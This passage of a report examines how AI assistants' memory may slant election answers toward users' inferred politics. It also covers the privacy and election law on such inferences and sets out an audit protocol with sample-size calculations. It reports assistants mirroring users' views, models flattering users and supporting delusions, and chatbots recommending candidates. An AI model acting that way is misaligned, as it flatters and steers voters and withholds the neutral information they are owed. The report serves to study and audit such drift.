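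These results weakened the simplest version of the filter-bubble theory, but three months may be too short to undo years of exposure. Later experiments on X found that feeds can affect attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) raised or lowered the number of hostile partisan posts in people's feeds for ten days, which changed their feelings toward the other party by about two points out of 100. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed moved users' views on some issues to the right, but the reverse switch had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, whose posts kept appearing in their feeds after the researchers turned the algorithm off.

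Assistants could have a similar lasting effect if they recommend different news outlets to liberals and conservatives, as ChatGPT and Grok did in Bisbee and colleagues' simulations. But a feed shows people posts all day, whether or not they want to see politics, while an assistant mostly answers what they ask.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measured whether long exposure to election answers tailored by memory changes voters' beliefs or votes. Velez and colleagues studied political opinions for eight weeks, but their assistant argued against users instead of mirroring them. Sharma and colleagues used a chatbot that agreed with people, but only for one session. Akbulut and colleagues compared assistants with and without memory over five days, but the conversations were about relationships.

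The effect of an answer could depend heavily on whether it agrees with the user's politics. People may resist information that contradicts their views and accept agreeable information without checking it. If so, mirroring users' politics would have a larger effect than the small one found for covertly opposing them. Or mirrored answers may change almost nothing, because they only repeat what people have already heard from friends and the news.

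### Small effects and a billion users

In the Princeton audit, memory moved answers toward the user's side by about 0.1 points on a scale from −3 to +3. An openly partisan chatbot, which might score a full 3, moved American voters by roughly three points out of 100. If the effect on opinion is proportional to the slant, memory would move a reader by about 0.1 points out of 100. This rough guess could be far off, because the American figure comes from people who preferred the candidate the chatbot opposed.

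In a state with 5 million voters, 400,000 would ask a chatbot about the election if they did so at the 8% rate Pew found among adults in its October survey. If tailored answers brought an extra 0.1% of them to the polls, that would add 400 votes. If the chatbot mirrored both sides equally and its users were evenly split, each party would gain 200 votes and the margin would stay the same. Even if all 400 votes went to one party, its margin would grow by less than 0.01 percentage points.

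Only people who vote in the same race can affect its result, so a billion users worldwide would not change this calculation. To move the margin by half a point, the total effect would have to be about sixty times as large. That could happen if 80% of voters asked an assistant, each answer had six times the effect, and all the gains went to one party. A default answer that leaned toward one party could give it all the gains more easily than mirroring each user's politics could.

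Tailored answers can also have stronger effects in some races than they do on average. Voters know far less about candidates for railroad commissioner than about candidates for president. Velez and colleagues expect persuasion to work less well in prominent elections than on obscure issues, so tailored answers may matter most in races at the bottom of the ballot, where margins can be a few hundred votes.

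Assistants that mirror both sides' views equally polarise voters, widening the gap between the parties' supporters even when the election result stays the same. How far the gap widens depends on how often people read tailored answers and how quickly the effect fades. Suppose each answer moves a reader by 0.1 points and 40% of any shift survives each month, close to what the first British experiment found. Someone who reads one such answer a month would never move more than 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17 points, while someone who reads one every day would eventually move about 3.3 points.

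The daily figure assumes that the thirtieth answer has as much effect as the first, and Velez and colleagues found no sign that the effect of their covert arguments built up over eight weeks. But the figure does suggest that asking an assistant one question before an election matters less than regularly getting news from it, and memory slanted ChatGPT's answers most when the subject was news.

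## Whether an assistant may lawfully infer and use political opinions

People could object to an assistant working out how they vote even if its memory never changed anyone's vote. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a baptism reading, a letter to an employer or advice about a prescription reveals something about their church, job or health without meaning to say anything about their politics.

### Privacy and context

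OpenAI's Model Spec borrows the idea of contextual integrity from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who developed it in "Privacy as Contextual Integrity" (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context*. Nissenbaum argues that people mostly want information to flow by the norms of the setting where they shared it, rather than to stay secret. Patients tell a doctor things they would hide from an employer, and expect the doctor to pass these on to a specialist but not a newspaper.

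Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes. When the Texan asked for help with a household budget, the terms were roughly "use this to plan my spending". If ChatGPT later uses the same notes to guess the Texan's party, the terms have changed, and ChatGPT now holds a new kind of information, a probable vote, which the Texan never supplied. A defender could say that nothing has flowed anywhere, since the recipient is still ChatGPT, but on Nissenbaum's account a change in any one of the five factors can breach the norm.

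If a doctor worked out from medical histories how each patient probably votes, then described a ballot measure on hospital funding differently to each of them, most patients would feel that the doctor had misused what they said, even if the doctor told nobody else. The secret ballot is also an unusually strong norm. It lets voters decide who learns how they voted, and an inference takes away some of that control. If the system stores its guess, a hacker could steal it or a government could demand it, and a wrong guess could do as much harm as a right one.

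A company may be unable to stop a model from guessing a user's politics, but it can decide what its software records and which notes reach the model. Its duty therefore applies mainly to storing the guess and acting on it. Some may object that nobody thinks a friend needs permission to guess someone's politics, but a friend can hardly avoid guessing and usually keeps the guess private.

The norms of a general-purpose assistant are harder to identify. People leave memory on because they want details to carry over from one subject to another. For example, a nut allergy mentioned in a recipe chat can improve a restaurant tip. For new practices like this, Nissenbaum also asks whether the flow of information serves the purposes of the setting it enters. In an election, the purpose is presumably a free and informed choice. Explaining child care policies to a parent can serve that purpose, especially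 if the parent has agreed to it, but guessing the parent's party and favouring it does not. On this view, telling an assistant about one's church doesn't permit it to infer how one votes, though with permission it could use that information to choose which policies to explain.

### Inferred opinions under the GDPR

European law comes fairly close to this view. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing personal data "revealing" political opinions unless an exception applies. The same article protects data about religion, health and union membership. For an assistant, the most relevant exception is explicit consent. Another covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but telling an assistant something in a private chat doesn't make it public. The GDPR wouldn't normally protect the Texan at home, but it would protect a hospital worker in Germany with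 the same chat history.

The Court of Justice of the EU decided in August 2022, in case C-184/20, that Article 9 also covers data from which others can deduce sensitive information. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of these declarations online. Readers could work out a person's sexual orientation from the name of a spouse or partner, even though no declaration stated it. The court held that publishing such names amounted to processing sensitive data, because a narrower reading would defeat the purpose of the extra protection.

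The ruling concerned sexual orientation, but the reasoning applies at least as well to political opinions. The court included indirect disclosure even though Article 9 refers to data "concerning" a person's sexual orientation, a word that might suggest a direct link. For political opinions, the article uses the broader word "revealing".

An inference doesn't have to be certain to fall under Article 9. In a 2024 case about online pharmacy orders, C-21/23, the court treated the orders as health data even though it was only probable that the customers would take the medicines themselves. A note that a user "probably votes Green" would therefore very likely be covered. The same applies to a political opinion that the user stated and ChatGPT saved, although Dash and colleagues found only about three such opinions among 2,050 memories.

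Notes about rent, day care and night shifts are harder to classify. A more workable interpretation of Article 9 would protect them only once the system infers the user's politics from them, or when the notes together make those politics obvious. Protecting every fact that correlates with voting would cover nearly everything an assistant remembers, including diet, occupation and postcode. Under the narrower interpretation, a company could store the night shifts to help with a budget, but would need explicit consent before using them to estimate the user's party. The court has not decided this for chatbots. The note about the baptism reading is easier to classify, since it may reveal a religious belief and so need Article 9 protection even if nobody uses it to guess a vote.

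Leaving memory switched on is probably not explicit consent to political profiling. The GDPR also bars organisations from reusing data for purposes incompatible with the one they collected it for, a rule close to Nissenbaum's test. A company could reply that its stated purpose was to personalise all answers. Its legal position would be stronger if the assistant asked whether it may use notes from other chats before answering an election question.

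Article 9 of the GDPR is the EU rule that applies most directly to the assistant itself, and a company that breaches it can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. But the rule is difficult to enforce when a model guesses a user's politics while writing a reply. Although the GDPR's definition of processing is broad enough to include such a guess, the assistant's memory contains no record of it for a regulator to find, and the company can say that the model was responding to the user's circumstances.

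Data protection law can also make political slant harder to detect, since a company can't compare its answers to conservatives and liberals without knowing which users are which. The European Union's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act left the GDPR in force but added a narrow permission to process sensitive data to find and correct bias. The company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. For systems outside the high-risk category, the permission covers only biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Partisan slant might qualify as a threat to fundamental rights, but the text doesn't mention it.

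### A ban on political profiling for advertisers

EU law is much stricter when the message is an advertisement. *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied almost in full since 10 October 2025, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2024). Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describe a ban on targeting online political advertising through profiling based on sensitive data. The exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR don't apply, so advertisers can't use such profiles even with explicit consent.

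The ban on using political beliefs to target political advertising also covers beliefs inferred from ordinary data, whether or not the inference is correct. Advertisers may use other personal data only if they collected it from the person concerned and that person gave separate, explicit consent to its use for political advertising. A party therefore couldn't lawfully pay OpenAI to show a message to Germans whose stored ChatGPT notes suggest that they vote Green.

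An assistant that uses the same notes to adjust its own answer does something technically similar, but the answer is probably not political advertising. The regulation covers messages that are by or for political actors, or that are "liable and designed" to influence an election or voting behaviour. When ChatGPT answers a voter's question, no candidate has ordered the answer, and OpenAI hasn't designed it to win votes.

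The company would not be exempt just because nobody paid it. The definition includes in-house activities, in which an organisation spreads a political message on its own behalf, and the targeting rules apply to these too. If a company's owners told its assistant to promote one candidate and to choose arguments according to each user's politics, they could well break the law.

Intention is harder to establish when answers shift toward users' views as a by-product of training. The recitals list evidence of design, such as a message's content, timing, audience and objective, but the message's actual effect isn't enough by itself to link it to voting. Proof that answers mirroring users' views had changed votes would therefore not be enough to make those answers advertising.

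The regulation also exempts political opinions published under editorial responsibility, unless a third party pays for them. This exemption protects newspapers, and a chatbot company might claim it too, but the company would then have to accept responsibility for answers that no editor has read.

### The AI Act's entry on influencing votes

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Point 8(b) of its Annex III includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, if people are directly exposed to the output. High-risk systems remain legal, but their providers must assess and reduce risks and meet requirements for accuracy and human oversight. The July amendments postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The duties did not apply to any assistant during the 2026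 elections.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, interpret the word "intended" narrowly. To fall under the entry, a system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". Recommendation feeds that show some political content among other things are outside it, even though they may affect opinions. The provider also defines the intended purpose, which gives a company considerable influence over how the law classifies its product.

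General-purpose chatbots are not classed as high-risk if they have "sufficient safeguards". The Commission's examples are a chatbot that clearly declines to give voting advice and one that provides only neutral, factual information about elections. Some assistants might not qualify. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published the day before the midterms, described chatbots that recommended candidates to American voters. After its 2025 test, the Dutch data protection authority suggested that chatbots giving voting advice could count as high-risk, according to Firstpost's *Don't let AI chatbots tell you how to vote*.

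An assistant that mirrors its users' politics is a borderline case. It may never recommend anyone, as ChatGPT almost never did in the Princeton audit, yet its information would not be fully neutral if memory slanted it. The draft chapter on elections doesn't address memory. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy reads the draft as treating a chatbot without the right safeguard like a dedicated voting adviser, but finds this "somewhat buried in the drafting" and asks the Commission to specify which safeguards are enough. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

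Under the draft, an AI system that asks for a voter's opinions and names the closest party is high-risk, but a static questionnaire with fixed scoring, such as the Wahl-O-Mat, doesn't count as an AI system. Oddly, an adaptive AI adviser that worked only from declared values, as Hall proposes, would therefore have more duties than a general assistant that guessed its users' politics without telling them, as long as the assistant's maker never intended it to influence votes.

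Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that categorise people by biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their political opinions. The ban doesn't cover inferences from the text of a chat. The European Commission points out that AI systems built into very large online platforms fall under the Digital Services Act, which requires those platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, including unintended risks. These duties could apply to Meta AI inside Facebook or Instagram.

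The table below applies the three main EU rules to four invented cases. The entries are interpretations of the legal texts, not court decisions, and the AI Act column shows how that law would apply in December 2027.

| Case | GDPR, Article 9 | Advertising regulation | AI Act, point 8(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party pays to reach users whose notes suggest they support it | Applies | Applies and forbids it | Covers the system that targets the message |
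| A company tells its assistant to promote one candidate, using guesses about users' politics | Applies | Probably applies and forbids it | Probably applies |
| An assistant guesses each user's party and leans toward it, though nobody intended this | Probably applies, but is hard to enforce | Probably doesn't apply | Unclear |
| An assistant covers child care because a user has children, without guessing their party | Probably doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |

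The Princeton audit makes mirroring, the third case, the most plausible, and the rules written for elections are weakest there because they depend on intent. Brazil's election court, by contrast, banned AI providers from ranking or recommending candidates, even at a user's request. That ban applies whatever the provider intended, but it doesn't prohibit a slant that stops short of a recommendation.

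### The United States has no general rule

No federal law gives Americans general control over what companies infer about their politics. Federal privacy statutes cover particular fields, such as health care and credit, and about twenty states have broader privacy laws.

The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, in force since July 2024, requires companies to get a person's consent before processing sensitive data. The definition includes data revealing religious beliefs or a health diagnosis but omits political opinions. The Texan's request for a baptism reading may therefore have more protection than a guess about the Texan's vote based on that request. Texans can also opt out of profiling, but only when it feeds into decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on loans, housing or jobs. An answer about a Senate race is unlikely to count as such a decision.

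Texas restricts companies to using personal data for purposes that are reasonably necessary for, or compatible with, those they have disclosed. This resembles the GDPR's rule on reusing data and has the same weakness, because a company can disclose a purpose as broad as personalisation.

California's privacy law is more useful against stored inferences, because its definition of personal information includes those a company draws to build a profile of someone's preferences or attitudes. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see such inferences even when the company generated them itself. But California's list of sensitive information, which includes religious beliefs and union membership, also leaves out political opinions. A separate California law on school technology does cover political affiliations. It bars companies from using such data to profile pupils,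 most of whom can't vote yet, for purposes unrelated to school.

### Ideological neutrality in federal purchases

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", under which federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Under the second principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

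An assistant that mirrors each user's politics would fit badly with the order's idea of a neutral tool. It might look balanced on average across all federal employees while giving each of them a slanted answer, and the order applies to individual outputs. Yet the assistant could comply with the order's more specific wording. If it mirrors users because people rated agreeable answers highly in training, the developer hasn't intentionally encoded a partisan judgement.

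The exception for judgements that users prompt clearly covers an employee who asks for the conservative case against a tax, but it is much less clear that an old note about a baptism "prompts" a conservative answer to a later question. A supplier could argue that the judgement is readily accessible if the assistant lists the notes it used, but OpenAI acknowledges that its own list may not show every factor.

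The order lets suppliers show that they are open about ideological judgements by providing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations. If suppliers evaluated the model without memory, these documents would not show how it treats a particular employee after six months of use.

The order governs federal contracts, so it doesn't give the Texan a right to neutral answers from a personal ChatGPT account, though a company might make the same changes to its consumer product for convenience. A law that required neutral answers from every private assistant would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

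Letting politicians define neutrality could also give them a way to punish answers they dislike. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general relied on consumer protection law to demand information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some of their chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. This objection is serious, but it doesn't apply to a privacy rule that only limits which notes an assistant may use.

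### What companies have promised

In the United States, voters therefore depend largely on companies' own rules. Most of these rules concern customers and advertisers. OpenAI, for example, refuses political ads in this election cycle and bans campaign messaging at scale. Bernard notes that this ban is narrower than OpenAI's formal policy, which prohibits any use for political campaigning, and suggests that the company is open to some other campaign uses.

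Anthropic prohibits a similar range of election-related uses, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, bans use for political campaigning. Meta's election statement covers labels for AI-generated advertising and protection for politicians' accounts, but Bernard found nothing in it about safeguards for Meta AI.

These policies bind campaigns and advertisers, not the assistant. OpenAI has refused political ads only for this election cycle, so it could accept them before the 2028 presidential election.

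OpenAI previously said it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details proactively. The current help page no longer includes that commitment, though ChatGPT may still be trained that way. Even the earlier statement was mainly about remembering sensitive details and did not clearly rule out guessing them from harmless ones.

ChatGPT also has locked chats, whose new messages don't personalise other conversations. A user could discuss politics in one without affecting answers elsewhere, at least until they permanently unlock it. But a locked chat can still draw on ordinary memory, so the day care notes could still influence an election answer there. Turning memory off or using an unpersonalised temporary chat would keep them out.

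In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the improved memory system is off by default, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter protected health information when using it, because the contract required by US health privacy law doesn't cover the feature. No comparable US law covers political opinions, and OpenAI's help page has no similar warning about them.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that publicly promised not to use inferred politics in its answers and then did so could face a case. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. OpenAI's Model Spec instructs ChatGPT to be objective by default and to distinguish what users said from what it inferred. But OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, which would make deception harder to prove.

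## How to audit an assistant for partisan drift caused by memory

To prove that a company had broken such a promise, someone would need to test its assistant with memory switched on. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish tests of political bias, but these vary only the question, not the person asking it. An assistant could do well on both and still give Democrats and Republicans different accounts of the same Senate race.

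### What the companies' tests measure

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called paired prompts. Each pair asks a model for help with the same contested topic from two opposing viewpoints. For example, one prompt asks for an essay defending the Democrats' health care policy and the other for an essay defending the Republicans'. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A Claude model grades the two responses for what Anthropic calls even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also checks whether the responses acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refused either request.

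In April 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the November 2025 round, the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

Paired prompts can reveal a net tilt, because a model loses points for helping one side more than the other. They are much less likely to reveal mirroring, where an assistant matches each user's politics, because a model that writes equally glowing essays for both sides has treated the two prompts alike. In Anthropic's November evaluation, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, although only 46% of its responses acknowledged an opposing view. One-sided answers are fine when users ask for them, but an assistant that used memory to give every voter their own side's case unasked would be just as symmetrical. Anthropic also evaluates single responses to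 short prompts, so the model has no earlier chats to draw on.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A GPT-5 model grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the question
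- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- declining to answer without a good reason

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, respectively. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions reduced the objectivity of answers more than charged conservative ones did.

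The second fault is close to mirroring, but it concerns slant in the user's question, and the Texan's question about the cost of living isn't slanted. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, although ChatGPT can use remembered details to word its searches.

OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that under 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Some of those users presumably had memory on, so this comes closer to testing memory's effect. But most chats aren't about politics. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. Mirroring is also hard to detect in a single response without comparing it with another user's answer.

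Independent election audits often don't test the effect of memory. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 responses from six chatbots, one for each combination of question, state and language. Every prompt came from a user with no account, memory or history, and they acknowledge that real users' stored details would shape the replies.

### Developer interfaces and consumer products

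Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets a program send prompts straight to a model. This is cheaper than using the ChatGPT website, but it bypasses software that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT, including memory.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) measured how much a model's behaviour differs between the API and the chat product. A simulated user brought 14 scenarios involving conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience to ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both, in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as in the chat product. It referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat product. ChatGPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour in the chat product, but the difference was smaller.

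Because the direction of the gaps differed between models, an auditor can't correct API results with a fixed adjustment. The scenarios were few and had little to do with elections, so the gaps may not be the same size for election questions. Memory doesn't explain the gaps, since the researchers used temporary chats.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, also found a gap between the API and the chatbot interface on ordinary test questions. Across seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with memory off, API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate, and also more consistent across attempts. Adding publicly circulated system prompts or changing the API's settings didn't reliably close the gap. Someone who pastes a user's notes into an API prompt is therefore testing something other than ChatGPT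 with memory, even if the notes are genuine.

### Four designs

An auditor can insert invented memories into a model, build up a history in test accounts, recruit real users, or use the provider's logs.

| Design | Can show | Can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Invented memories | Whether a particular note changes an answer | Which notes a commercial product would save or use |
| Test accounts | How a product turns conversations into notes and answers | Whether real users' histories have the same effect |
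| Real users' accounts | How much answers change for the people in the study | Which note or part of the system caused the change |
| Provider's logs | How often answers change across all users, and which notes the model received | Anything that outsiders can check without the company's help |

Testing an assistant with invented memories gives the clearest evidence of whether memory causes the drift. Hagar ran the experiment on news sources with TRACE, purpose-built software that varies one component at a time and records everything the model receives. Each answer generated with a memory was paired with one generated without it, using the same model and the same order of search results. A memory about a houseplant served as a placebo, to test whether even a nonpolitical memory would change the answers.

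Auditors can use test accounts to include the company's own memory system in the audit. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a study of privacy risks in five commercial assistants, used software to type prompts into the assistants' ordinary web pages because the APIs had no long-term memory. The researchers still had to log in by hand, and Replika accepted text only one character at a time.

Realistic histories are harder to produce than the software. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu had to argue with ChatGPT before it saved most of the political views they wanted it to save. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a way to create more varied accounts. A language model plays a person with a given age, city and education, and one of nine political types defined by Pew. These characters may still bring up politics more often than real people, who mostly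 ask about other things.

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* compared simulated users with 800 real ones. When asked to recommend companies, models suggested Tesla 93% of the time through the API but 35% in real accounts. Adding other people's old chats to the prompt produced less varied answers than real accounts did, while adding a short invented profile tended to produce more varied ones. These results concern variety rather than political slant, but they suggest that an audit based on invented profiles could exaggerate the effect of memory.

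A field audit such as the Princeton one avoids that problem, but it can only switch all of a user's memory on or off. The provider could turn memory off for a random share of election questions, compare millions of answers and look up which notes the model had received. But it would have to guess which party users supported or rely on volunteers to tell it, and the public would have to trust its account of the results.

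### A protocol in seven steps

The steps below suit invented memories and test accounts, where the auditor controls the notes.

1. Fix the questions and the scoring rules, and publish them in a sealed or dated form before collecting any answers. Include candidates' positions, voting advice and news, and some obscure races as well as the Senate. Leave out wording that hints at a party.
2. Write one set of notes and change only its political content. All versions might mention rent, day care and night shifts. One adds that the user volunteered for a Republican campaign, another that it was a Democratic campaign, and a neutral version that it was a food bank.
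3. Prepare a second set with indirect clues, such as the baptism reading and the hunting rifle in one version and the vegan menu and the Pride banner in another. Real notes look more like these than like party labels.
4. Put each question to each version several times, in new chats and random order. Submit the versions close together, so that a model update or breaking news affects all of them. Wang and colleagues held their sessions back until all were ready and then sent the prompts within seconds of each other.
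5. Remove any mention of the campaign or the food bank from the answers and shuffle them. At least two models from different companies then rate the slant without knowing which notes lay behind each answer.
6. Ask Democrats and Republicans to rate a random sample of the same answers.
7. Report mirroring and net tilt separately, with the amount of chance variation between repeated answers.

If N, D and R are the average slant with neutral, Democratic and Republican notes, and positive numbers favour Republicans:

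mirroring = (R − D) ÷ 2

net tilt = (R + D) ÷ 2 − N

Suppose the averages are −0.3 with neutral notes, −0.5 with Democratic notes and +0.1 with Republican notes. Mirroring is 0.3 points, and the net tilt is 0.1 points toward the Republicans. The neutral answers already lean slightly Democratic, and the auditor should report that lean too because neither formula measures it.

The three versions of the user differ only in politics, so mirroring measured by comparing them can't come from other remembered details, such as the day care or the rent, as it could in a comparison of memory on with memory off.

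### Checking the judges

Model judges are consistent, but their agreement can hide repeated mistakes. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness ratings, while human graders doing a similar task agreed on 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

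It is hard to check models against human judgment. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two human graders' scores correlated at only 0.41, and each grader agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other. Political slant may be even harder to grade because raters bring their own politics, though they don't always divide by party. Harrison (2025) reports a study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics.

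An auditor should average the ratings within each party, then give the two averages equal weight and publish both. If the parties disagree about where neutral is but agree that an answer moved to the right when the notes changed, the finding of drift is fairly safe. If they disagree about whether the answer moved, more ratings from models won't resolve the disagreement.

The auditor can also check the judge with a short answer about two fictional politicians. The judge rates the answer once as written and again with the party labels swapped. If it gives the first version −1, it should give the second +1. If it gives the second +0.4 instead, its ratings depend on the party names as well as the text.

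An audit should record refusals separately from the slant of answers. If an assistant compares the candidates for a Democrat but declines to discuss them with a Republican, the average slant of the answers it gave won't show the difference. Timoneda treated refusals as results rather than missing data, and validated the study's two model judges against human coding.

### Measures that need no judge

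An auditor can record which candidate an answer names first, how many words it gives each one, and whether it recommends anyone. If the order changes with the notes far more often than it does between repeats with the same notes, memory is affecting the answer, regardless of how a judge rates the tone.

Hagar classified sources using published ratings of news outlets' political leanings. The analysis counted the first three articles cited, but counting only the first, or all of them, gave much the same results for both party labels and preferred publishers. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced what five models searched for, found and cited when asked about the 2026 Senate races. Tailoring can show up in the wording of a search, before the model starts writing its answer.

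To detect omitted facts, an auditor needs a list of what a complete answer contains. De la Fuente and colleagues compiled full answers from official sources before they coded any responses, and States United checked lists of candidates for missing names. For the Senate race, the list might have eight items: each candidate's position on housing, child care, taxes and energy. If answers based on Democratic notes include all four of the Democrat's positions and only two of the Republican's, and answers based on Republican notes do the reverse, the assistant is mirroring by omission.

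Counts can miss biased wording, since an answer can name both candidates and give them equal space while describing one as sensible and the other as reckless. Some counts also have no political meaning, such as which candidate comes first in a list that might just be alphabetical. Counts work best alongside judges' ratings, and a finding that appears in both is much harder to dismiss as a quirk of the rating scale.

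### Finding the cause

Drift can enter when the assistant writes a memory, when it selects memories for a question, or when the model writes the answer. Each stage has a different remedy, so auditors who find drift should also identify where it entered.

To test what an assistant saves to memory, an auditor can hold equivalent conversations in two accounts, one conservative and one liberal, and compare the saved notes. If the assistant saves "supports gun control" from one account and nothing from the other, the imbalance starts with what it saves. Users in Europe also have a legal right to obtain their notes, which is how Dash and colleagues collected the notes they studied.

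Selection, meaning which saved notes the system retrieves, is harder to see from outside. The auditor gives both accounts equivalent notes and asks about the Senate race. If the system retrieves the note about campaign work for the Republican but not for the Democrat, the problem is in selection. ChatGPT's list of sources shows some of what it retrieved, but it is not a full record. TRACE logs every note at each stage, but only in open-source software whose memory works differently from ChatGPT's.

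In the last stage, the auditor bypasses the memory system and gives the notes directly to the model. If the answers still diverge when the two versions of the notes differ only in politics, the model itself is responding to the user's party. The auditor then gives the model fixed search results, as Hagar did, to measure how much of the divergence came from different searches.

A company might fix the first problem by changing what the assistant saves, and the second by withholding political notes from the assistant when it answers election questions. Only the third is a reason to retrain the assistant or give it new instructions, and withholding the notes might solve that one too.

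### How many answers an audit needs

A small audit would probably miss a shift like the 0.10 standard deviations in the Princeton audit. Auditors commonly aim for 80% power, which means that they would detect a real shift four times out of five, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two separate groups of answers, the number needed in each is:

n = 2 × 7.85 ÷ d²

d is the shift measured in standard deviations, and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power and a 5% risk of a false positive. With d = 0.10, the audit needs 1,570 answers with memory and another 1,570 without it.

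Pairing reduces the number. When the same question goes to the same user with and without memory, the two answers share much of their content, and comparing them directly removes the variation they share. If r is the correlation between paired answers:

pairs = 2 × (1 − r) × 7.85 ÷ d²

| Shift to detect, in standard deviations | Separate answers per setting | Pairs, if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 3,140 |
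| 0.10 | 1,570 | 785 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 200 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many pairs. This matters for net tilt, which may be smaller than mirroring. Suppose an assistant has equal numbers of Republican and Democratic users, and Republicans' answers move 0.15 toward their side while Democrats' move 0.05 toward theirs. Mirroring then averages 0.10, but the net tilt is only 0.05. An audit with 785 pairs would probably detect the mirroring and miss the tilt.

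These figures assume that every pair is independent, but pairs from the same user are not. If a user's notes contain only recipes, memory will have little effect on any of the political answers the assistant gives them, so a hundred questions will mostly repeat the same finding.

Suppose each user answers m questions, and c measures how alike memory's effects are within one user, from 0 (no more alike than between strangers) to 1 (identical). Then:

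users = 785 × (1 + (m − 1) × c) ÷ m

| Questions per user | Users needed if c = 0.05 | Users needed if c = 0.2 | Users needed if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 189 | 283 | 471 |
| 10 | 114 | 220 | 432 |
| 20 | 77 | 189 | 413 |

With c at 0.2, asking each user 20 questions instead of 10 reduces the number of users needed by only 31, and the audit needs at least 157 users however many questions it asks. An audit with 160 participants, like Princeton's, would need to ask each one seven questions if c were 0.05 and more than 200 if it were 0.2. Auditors should therefore publish c, which they can estimate from a pilot.

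Repeating the same question adds even less information, because it only averages out chance differences between replies. Similarly, ten thousand answers from two test accounts still come from only two histories. The same problem arises with many questions on a few topics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a significant effect of wording in all 40 comparisons when they treated question pairs as independent, and in 38 when they allowed for similarity within topics.

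### What should count as failure

Statistical significance is a poor pass mark. With enough answers, an auditor can detect a shift too small to matter, and with too few, a badly slanted assistant will pass. Requiring a score of zero doesn't work either, because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero under its strict grading rules.

A better test sets a limit on the shift in advance and passes the assistant only if the whole range of plausible values for the shift, usually a 90% confidence interval, lies within that limit. With a limit of 0.10 standard deviations, an audit would need about 860 pairs to give an assistant with no drift an 80% chance of passing. A small audit then hurts the company's chances of passing instead of helping them, which gives the company a reason to pay for a large one.

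The limit is a political choice as much as a technical one. Reasonable starting limits might be 0.10 standard deviations for mirroring and 0.05 for net tilt, because a tilt is more likely to change an election result. Verifying the tighter limit would take about 3,400 pairs. Auditors should also state the limit in points on the rating scale, because if an assistant's answers hardly vary, the standard deviation is tiny and the assistant could fail over a trivial shift.

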